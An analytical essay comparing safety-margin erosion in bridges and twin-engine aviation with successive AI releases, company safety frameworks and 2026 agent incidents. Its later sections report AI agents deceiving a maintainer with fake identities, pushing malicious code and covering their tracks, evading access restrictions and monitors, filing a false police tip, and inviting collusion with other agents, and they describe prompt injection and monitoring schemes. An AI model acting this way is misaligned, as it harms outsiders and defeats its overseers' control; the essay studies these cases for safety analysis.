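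A longer list of failures makes an evenly spaced pattern much easier to find. If notable failures happened at random, once every five years on average, the chance of finding another 28 to 33 years after any given one would be about 70 percent. The chance of finding a chain of four such gaps would be at least 24 percent, and a historian can try many starting points. Sibly and Walker looked for failures that had changed how engineers understood a type of bridge, but such judgments are hard to make without noticing the dates.

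The evidence from around 2000 is inconclusive. London's Millennium Bridge, a very shallow suspension footbridge, opened in June 2000 and swayed so much under pedestrians that the authorities closed it two days later. This fits Sibly and Walker's mechanism well, because a force that designers had largely ignored turned out to be critical in a slender new design. But the bridge did not collapse, nobody died, and engineers stopped the swaying with dampers. If this case counts, so do similar problems with other bridges in other years. Meanwhile, the longest cable-stayed span grew from 2,808 feet in 1995 to 3,622 feet in 2012 without the predicted disaster.

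The mechanism deserves more confidence than the thirty-year period, but it doesn't make failure inevitable. After the Tacoma Narrows bridge fell, engineers tested models in wind tunnels and designed roadways to resist twisting. By 2022 the longest suspension span was 6,637 feet, more than twice the length of the Tacoma Narrows span, and no major suspension bridge had failed in the same way. Designers had kept building longer spans while accounting for the effects of wind that their predecessors had overlooked.

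### Twin-engine airliners

Aviation is a clearer case of people reducing a safety margin in stages without a disaster. From 1953, American rules generally kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed the aircraft could fly on one engine. If one engine failed, the pilots would have to reach land before the other failed too. The limit ruled out direct routes across much of the ocean, so airlines used aircraft with three or four engines, which cost more to run.

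Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines in use when the rule began. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration started to allow approved airlines to fly certain twin-engine aircraft up to 120 minutes from an airport. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988, and in 2007 it generally allowed for longer times. The Boeing 777 received approval for 330 minutes in 2011. At each stage, the regulator set a maximum in-flight shutdown rate for that type of engine across the world's fleet.

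| From | Time allowed from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the other engine fails during a full diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 2007 | Over 180 minutes (330 in this example) | 0.01 | 1 in 18,000 |

The last column multiplies the maximum shutdown rate by the length of the diversion. That length nearly tripled, but the calculated risk of a diversion fell because the rules required more reliable engines for each extension.

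The usual route to approval also required experience. An aircraft and engine combination generally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service, and an airline normally had to operate for a year at 120 minutes before it could move to 180 minutes. The aircraft also needed reliable backup electrical power and enough fire suppressant for its cargo hold to last 15 minutes longer than the diversion.

This approach avoids much of the difficulty of proving that a disaster is very unlikely, because single engine shutdowns are survivable and happen often enough to count. On a ten-hour flight at the 180-minute standard, the chance of losing one engine is about 1 in 2,500, and the chance of then losing the other during a three-hour diversion is 1 in 17,000, so the chance of losing both is about 1 in 42 million. By the rule of three, regulators would need about 125 million flights without a double failure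 to demonstrate that figure directly, but only 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown to demonstrate the shutdown rate behind it.

The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes the two engines fail independently. In 1983 a three-engine Eastern Air Lines jet lost all its engines near Miami because mechanics had left O-rings off the same part of each one. The crew restarted an engine and landed. The extended-range rules therefore restrict having the same mechanic do the same work on both engines. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic ran out of fuel because a mismatched part caused a leak. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided to an airport in the Azores. All 306 people aboard survived, but the shutdown limits would not have prevented the emergency.

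The record is nonetheless very good. In the forty years after 1985, no twin-engine airliner crashed because its second engine failed for an unrelated reason during one of these long diversions. In 2003 a United Airlines Boeing 777 flew for about three hours over the Pacific on one engine and landed safely in Hawaii. Such diversions were rare, so the record is better evidence of how seldom engines fail than of how well crews cope when they do.

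Much of Starbuck and Milliken's description applies here, since success was a reason for each extension and airlines wanted the savings. The difference is that people decided beforehand which events would count against moving on, as in the 3+3 rule for cancer drugs. They also counted partial failures instead of treating every safe landing as a success, and the regulator could withdraw an approval. The process also had a natural end, because 330 minutes is enough for nearly every route an airline would want to fly.

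Regulators did not always require a service record. When the Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, before it had carried any passengers, they allowed it to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. Its makers had substituted a test program that included 1,000 flights by one aircraft. This worked, but it relied on engineers knowing which failures to test for, and they had learned much of that from earlier twin-engine aircraft.

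Extended-range flying reduced the safety margin measured in minutes from an airport, but not the margin measured by the calculated chance of losing both engines. The case therefore shows that repeated extensions after success need not end in disaster, but it gives no reason to think an organization can safely cut a margin without strengthening something else.

### The missing cases

Marcus and Nichols listed four disasters: Three Mile Island, the chemical leak in Bhopal, India, Challenger, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Before each one, people had ignored warnings and the organization had been cutting costs. The list is persuasive, but it includes no organizations that ignored warnings and cut costs without having a disaster.

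Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 organizations cut their safety margins after successes, and that 2 percent of organizations have a disaster whether they cut or not. There will be 16 disasters among those that cut and four among those that did not. The cuts make no difference in this example, but someone who investigates only the 20 disasters will find that 80 percent followed cuts and may blame the cuts. To learn that the cuts had no effect, the investigator would also need information about the other 980 organizations.

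If cuts raised the risk, the investigator would still need those cases. If the disaster rate were 2 percent after cuts and 0.5 percent without them, there would be 16 disasters after cuts and one without, so the share of disasters that followed cuts would rise from 80 to 94 percent. An investigator who did not know how common cuts were in general could not tell from either percentage how dangerous they were.

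Studying only successes causes the opposite error. Marcus and Nichols note that researchers who thought accidents were inevitable had mostly studied accidents, while those who thought hazardous organizations could be very reliable had mostly studied reliable ones. The twin-engine airliners attract attention because the extensions went well, so they can show that disaster is avoidable but not how often organizations avoid it.

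Even a sample that includes organizations with and without accidents can mislead if researchers look more thoroughly for cuts to safety margins after a disaster. For a fair comparison, researchers would search just as hard in organizations that had no accident, and would include some with similar technology and cost pressures that did not reduce their margins.

Studies of whole industries avoid part of the problem. The economist Nancy Rose compared the finances and safety records of American airlines, including airlines that had done well. Marcus and Nichols report that less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents. But Rose had no direct evidence that those airlines had spent less on maintenance or equipment. Matching accident rates to each airline's maintenance records would better test whether smaller margins were responsible.

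## Which safety margins have moved in successive AI releases

Some AI developers have left a dated record of their safety margins, so researchers can look for cuts without working backward from a disaster. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published and repeatedly revised a safety framework, a set of rules for which capabilities require which tests and protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development and the timing of tests among the topics these policies cover. The revisions show what each company changed and often why. Starbuck and Milliken's argument concerns only changes that companies made because earlier releases went well, but companies also change margins in response to rivals, new evidence or more capable models.

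### What a margin is for an AI system

A bridge's safety margin is the gap between the load it carries and the load that would break it. AI models have only indirect equivalents. One is how long developers test a model before release. Another is whether they keep the model, or its most dangerous skills, away from most people. For an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, a third is how much they restrict what it may do and have people check its actions. A fourth is how far a model's skills fall short of the level that developers think calls for stronger protection.

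The company chose that level, and harm may begin above or below it. Crossing it need not use up the safety margin if the company adds effective protections. But the company can also change the level, much as some at NASA proposed to count only broken turbine blades as failures.

For years, the main safety margin was that the models were weak. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company had been confident its models were safe to release because of their limitations. This margin takes no work to maintain, but it disappears as models improve, even if nobody relaxes a rule.

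### Access, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because the company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It first released a version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

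Between these steps, researchers studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This comes close to rational experimentation, since OpenAI took small steps, left time to observe the results, and took the next step partly because nothing had gone wrong. But two computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so OpenAI was preventing less misuse by holding its model back. The lack of known misuse was also weak evidence, since spammers have little reason to report their methods.

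In 2020 OpenAI required customers to apply to use GPT-3 and kept the model on its own computers. It could therefore cut off anyone who misused GPT-3, which had been impossible with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

OpenAI returned to downloadable models in August 2025, releasing all at once a model with about 117 billion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as GPT-2. It had first trained a version for dangerous tasks and judged that even this version did not reach its threshold for stronger protection. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* also gives the strategic reason that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards others follow.

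By September 2026, the gap between limited and general release could be very short. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying customers within days, but kept the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. GPT-2's staged release had taken almost nine months. This comparison exaggerates the loss of margin, though, because OpenAI can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

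### The distance to the thresholds

Anthropic set an explicit margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It wanted its tests to give warning early enough that a model could receive six times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency, before reaching a dangerous level. A year later, it acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, and it revised the policy to note the problem.

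The same review found that Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. This resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, because Anthropic loosened a rule after departing from it without visible harm. But Anthropic published the departure, and a thorough test every six months may find more than a hurried one every three.

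By February 2026, Anthropic often could not tell how far its models were from a threshold. The models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either (Anthropic, 2026). A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could automate much of its own research, although it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold.

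The margin between OpenAI's models and the company's highest cybersecurity threshold disappeared in less than a year and a half. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its most advanced models could not pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level for models that could remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level for its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that level on September 1. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

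By 2026, OpenAI had built a model that reached its Critical threshold, which it defined the same way as in 2025.

### What the companies promised to do there

Anthropic's promises became less binding as its models approached the higher levels in its safety policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's protections kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what other companies did from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added a "roadmap" of public goals that were not hard commitments.

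Anthropic gave three reasons: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might not be able to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state-backed hackers as "currently not possible." Anthropic did not give a record of safe releases as a reason.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person account by someone who helped develop the idea, describes the hope behind the original policy, which was that a company would work urgently on protections if its own policy said it could not safely train a model without them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The company now has a weaker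 rule forcing it to stop, but readers get more information about the risk because Anthropic also promised risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

OpenAI's wording changed in a similar direction. Its 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Since 2025 it has required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its leaders judge whether they do on the advice of an internal safety group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison, praises the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objects that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

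The 2025 framework was stricter for Critical models: OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI paused some work on Astra, added protections that it judged sufficient under the existing framework, and released the model on September 3. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether the controls it adopted that August count as the Critical standard it had yet to specify. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no revised framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

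Google DeepMind's revisions were less dramatic. It built its framework around "critical capability levels," at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a summary of the February 2025 version, mentions strategies for detecting and monitoring deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. In version 3.0, published in September 2025, the company called its approach to models that might undermine human control exploratory. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set no explicit criteria for accepting or rejecting that risk, so there was no agreed point from which to measure a margin. Version 3.1, in April 2026, raised the security standard for misuse risks and added "tracked" levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside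 analysis, describes these changes as improvements but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment with little external accountability.

Companies can also drop a risk from the framework. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, arguing that it did not meet the framework's criteria and that other policies would handle it. Zvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because the earlier Critical threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI later included risk tiers for a related category, "harmful manipulation," in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for its legal duties in California and the European Union.

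### Clauses about rivals

The clearest evidence of competition is in companies' conditions for lowering their safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic reserved this for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. By October 2024 its policy also covered the case where an ordinary competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

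OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report published the same day, linked the change to growing pressure to release models quickly. To relax its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

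The last condition limits a race to the bottom. Two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay above the other. A third company that ignored it could still pull both down to just above its own level. The clause makes this margin easier to cut, but OpenAI did not cite it when explaining the Astra release, and there is no sign that OpenAI has cut the margin.

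### Time for testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. More than 100 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release in 2024, according to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days for some safety tests. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Critics also objected that month that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*.

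OpenAI explained its faster testing by saying that new training methods let it produce better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies by experts to check them. Automation could fit as much testing into fewer days. Suppose that testers take 60 days on average to find a dangerous capability and are equally likely to find it on any day. They have a 95 percent chance of finding it in 180 days, but only an 11 percent chance in a week. If automation makes them ten times as fast, their chance in a week rises to 69 percent. They would have to be about 26 times as fast to do 180 days' work in a week.

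The reports do not include the figures needed for this comparison, such as the hours testers spent on each model and how quickly they found its flaws. Automation also helps most with dangers someone has already thought to test for. A person who spends two months trying unexpected things may find a problem that no existing automated test covers.

Developers have also become more selective about when to repeat tests. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training progress. Its 2025 framework tied assessments to the first external release of a new frontier model, with further assessments for some later versions. OpenAI's 2025 rules ordinarily require no additional safety measures for a model derived from one it had already judged below High, unless the company has reason to expect a significant increase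 in capability. This saves effort on trivial updates, but it shares a weakness with NASA's preflight reviews, which concentrated on differences from earlier missions.

### Agents, permissions and human review

Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in 2023. By early 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and take many steps without human involvement. An agent can act on its own mistake, while a wrong answer in a chat window does little until someone acts on it.

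Early agents often asked users for approval. Operator, a browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, asked users to confirm before actions such as placing an order. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, launched a month later and by default asked permission before editing files or running most commands. Software has since taken over some of this review. OpenAI has an "auto-review" system that can reject an agent's proposed action, and with Astra it added monitors that can pause a task. A user may then have to approve the action before the agent continues.

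Some users have stopped checking each step. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent, as one would expect if trust grows with success. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many may have moved from approving each action to watching for trouble. People who trusted the agent more from the start may also have been more likely to become regular users.

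In a 2025 essay that Willison quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to companies that treat the output of language models as reliable even though the models do not consistently follow instructions. He argues that over time these companies relax their guard or skip human oversight because "it worked last time," and that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

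Rehberger is especially concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 ordinary pages without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such pages is probably below 3 in 10,000. If none of the pages contained an attack, this record is almost no evidence of how the agent would handle one. An attacker can also try many versions in private and publish the one that works, so even a low average failure rate offers limited protection.

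His argument works better as a criticism of inferring safety from past safety than as an explanation of why companies gave agents more power. An agent that can do more is also more useful, and a company that holds back may lose customers, so a vendor could understand prompt injection and still accept the risk. To show that success caused the change, one would need evidence that vendors removed checks because they had gone through a period without serious incidents. Simon Willison, a programmer who has long worried about these attacks, says people may not care enough to act until one causes economic harm that makes headlines, which is closer to getting used to the risk than to calculating it.

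### Protections that companies added

Some margins have widened. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" protections, the first set above its ordinary standard, to Claude Opus 4. They included software that screens requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. Eight days earlier, in what it called a minor revision, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by any sophisticated insider. Previously the standard had excluded only insiders compromised by a state. The protections were therefore clearly stronger than those on earlier models, but weaker than the standard Anthropic had set two weeks before.

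OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 after an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Astra's test results came in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but now required monitoring of all such training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

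One part of this margin shrank at the same time. Monitors rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra respected security restrictions better than Sol did. In one test with tempting targets outside the assigned task, Sol pursued them 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI thus had more monitoring and a better-behaved model, but each monitor may have been less likely to catch bad behavior.

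Outsiders have gained earlier access as well. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. In August 2026, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced its concern about the model and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organizations to test its capabilities. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot that placed assessors from four outside organizations on site to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. Such access can uncover problems that the company missed, but how much it widens the margin depends on how long the outsiders have and whether the company must wait for their findings.

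### What caused the changes

| Change | Effect on the margin | Cause that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2, 2019 | Narrower | Past success, and copies by others |
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval, 2024 | Longer gaps, perhaps better tests | Unclear |
| OpenAI adds a clause about rivals, 2025 | Easier to narrow | Competition |
| OpenAI shortens some tests, 2025 | Probably narrower | Competition and automation |
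| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard, 2025 | Narrower than planned | Unclear |
| Anthropic switches on ASL-3, 2025 | Wider | Changed capability |
| Anthropic rewrites its policy, 2026 | Weaker promises, more disclosure | Competition, politics and new evidence about testing |
| Experienced users let agents act without asking | Narrower, partly offset by interruptions | Probably past success |
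| OpenAI restricts and monitors Astra, 2026 | Wider | New evidence and changed capability |

Past success is a likely cause in only two of these cases, and one of them concerns users more than developers. The cases therefore give little support to the idea that companies are reducing AI safety margins mainly because earlier releases went well. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI rejected that reasoning for new kinds of risk. It called past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but added that new ones might require significant safeguards against harms that had never occurred.

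The written record may still understate the influence of success, because a company is more likely to publish a technical reason for relaxing a rule than to admit that it has stopped worrying. Success can also affect how people respond to competition, since a manager who has seen many safe releases may find it easier to match a rival's schedule. Minutes of internal meetings might separate the two causes. The timing of revisions might too, since companies should relax their rules after long periods without incidents if success matters most, and soon after a rival's release if competition does. However, a handful of revisions at three companies is too few for that test.

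Competition does not explain everything either. The August 2026 pause delayed OpenAI's research while rivals continued theirs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, usually the more publicly cautious company, had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The companies had different models and evidence, so their choices do not show which was more careful.

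A change in capability is the hardest cause to weigh because it can reduce a safety margin even as every rule becomes stricter. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell by a factor of almost five, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. If a successful request to Astra could do ten times as much damage as one to Sol, the expected harm from the same number of attempts would still be about twice as high, before counting OpenAI's other protections. Nobody has a figure for that damage comparable to OpenAI's refusal rates.

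## What a release without disaster says about the next AI system

AI developers say they release their systems in steps partly to learn about the dangers. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and it is the closest the industry has come to declaring a policy of rational experimentation. The policy works only if each system's behavior is a good guide to the next one's, but systems released a few months apart can differ a great deal.

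### The case for releasing in steps

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that developers should deploy less powerful versions first, because what seems right in theory often plays out strangely in practice. Developers would then avoid having only "one shot to get it right." He wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration."

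Real use reveals problems that testers miss. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have a 1 percent chance of seeing it, but a million conversations with the public would produce about ten cases. If the model is still fairly weak, those cases may do little damage before the developer fixes the fault. Gradual release also gives outsiders time to prepare. Software companies can fix security flaws before attackers get better tools, and legislators can write rules for systems they have seen.

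Holding back could also make the eventual step larger. If a developer trains better models for three years and releases none of them, the public will get three years of progress at once. Altman similarly thought that powerful AI would probably develop more gradually if it arrived sooner, because less spare computing power would be available. These arguments are weaker if the developer also stops training, although its rivals and the chip makers would carry on.

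The strongest argument for iterative deployment rests on a comparison with the alternatives. Nobody can prove a new kind of system safe in advance, because testers look mainly for dangers they have already thought of, so developers must expect surprises. If harm grows the further a system goes past the safe limit, small steps make those surprises easier to survive.

OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's abilities seemed to require. It now expects a continuous series of improving systems, in which developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. If that assumption is wrong and progress does come in jumps, the original reason for caution still applies.

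### Agents on the live internet in 2026

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated computer networks. In each of 122 runs, an agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

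In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

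Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder problems. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Models also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to evade limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

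One case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic had released the previous year. On July 18, its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

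Anthropic called most of these behaviors "persistence," meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task. AISI gave a similar explanation for Mythos 5. A mistake in the instructions for some runs had made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution, but Mythos 5 also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed.

### Similar systems and small steps

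Sound gradual probing requires each system to resemble the last. The AISI test shows how much models can differ under the same conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions at nine out of 43, or 21 percent. Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. By the upper-bound method applied earlier to the shuttle, 44 clean runs make a rate above about 7 percent implausible. Anyone who had applied that figure to Mythos 5 would have underestimated its rate by a factor of three. (The 21 percent is uncertain too, because some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind.)

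AISI had made a mistake of this kind. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not seemed clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI's safety margin shrank because more capable models were using the same permissions.

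The gains from one model to the next can also be large. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, compared with about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The index measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

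A score can double after a much smaller improvement in the underlying skills. If a project has 20 parts and fails when any one goes wrong, an agent only has to improve its reliability on each part from 92.5 to 95.7 percent to raise its success rate from 21 to 41.3 percent. A cyberattack can also be a long task that one mistake ruins, so a modest gain in reliability could greatly increase the number of attacks that succeed.

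A highway department knows how heavy a truck is before letting it onto a bridge. AI developers choose how much computing power and data to use, but they learn how capable a model is only after training it. Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index shows that developers cannot assume the next model will be only slightly more capable than the last. The index measures useful work, so the score does not show that Fable 5.2 is twice as dangerous.

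### Warnings, delays and retreat

Some harm from AI grows gradually. If a chatbot's medical advice gets slightly worse, users' complaints may alert the developer before many people are seriously hurt. The attack on the open-source project had a much sharper threshold, because the maintainer could only approve or reject the code, and approval might have spread it to everyone who installed the next version. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The good outcome is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with a slightly more persuasive agent or a busier maintainer.

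A developer also needs to learn about a problem before taking the next step. The delays in 2026 varied widely:

| Event | When it happened | When someone learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 targets real people in AISI's test | From July 25 | AISI's security team, July 28 | 3 days |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | July 18 | Philadelphia police, October 7 | 81 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | Anthropic, August | About 7 months |

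AISI discovered its incident when general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. The police learned about the false tip only because Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the date.

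Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. A second search found the fourth, the January incident, in a set of transcripts that had been overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

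If a developer released a model every two months and took seven months to find a problem, it would release three more models before learning about the first one's fault. It could reduce that number by spacing its releases further apart or finding problems faster. Anthropic has worked on finding problems faster. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects in real time when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

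A developer that withdraws a model cannot always undo what an agent has already done on other people's systems. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users it had contacted. Withdrawing a model also becomes harder once customers depend on it.

These incidents happened during testing and internal use, so a developer that counted only public releases would have missed them. Agents in tests may have fewer safeguards than the public version, and staff may use a model for months before its release. AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents in internal research, as well as from people who misuse public models. But AISI deliberately removed protections that ordinary users cannot switch off, so its 21 percent figure does not show how often the public version would misbehave.

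### A limit touched safely, or a warning absorbed

Supporters of iterative deployment can reasonably count the 2026 incidents as a success. Most of the problems appeared in tests, did little or no harm and led to changes. AISI published its findings within eight days of discovering the incident. It now requires staff to justify giving agents internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. AISI (2026) wrote in a follow-up that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

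Anthropic also retreated, much like an operator who stops at the first crack. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was modifying its training to make such behavior less likely. Axios describes a further precaution in its headline, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

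Critics can answer that the companies responded to the warning but continued their work. Many of the changes improve containment and monitoring without limiting how capable the next model may be. Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some work but that neither was stopping. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 a month after announcing the website incidents.

People can also compare each new incident with earlier ones. In October, Anthropic judged the website cases significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. The judgment is plausible, but NASA also compared new foam damage with damage that earlier flights had survived. The original expectation was that models in tests would not act against outsiders at all.

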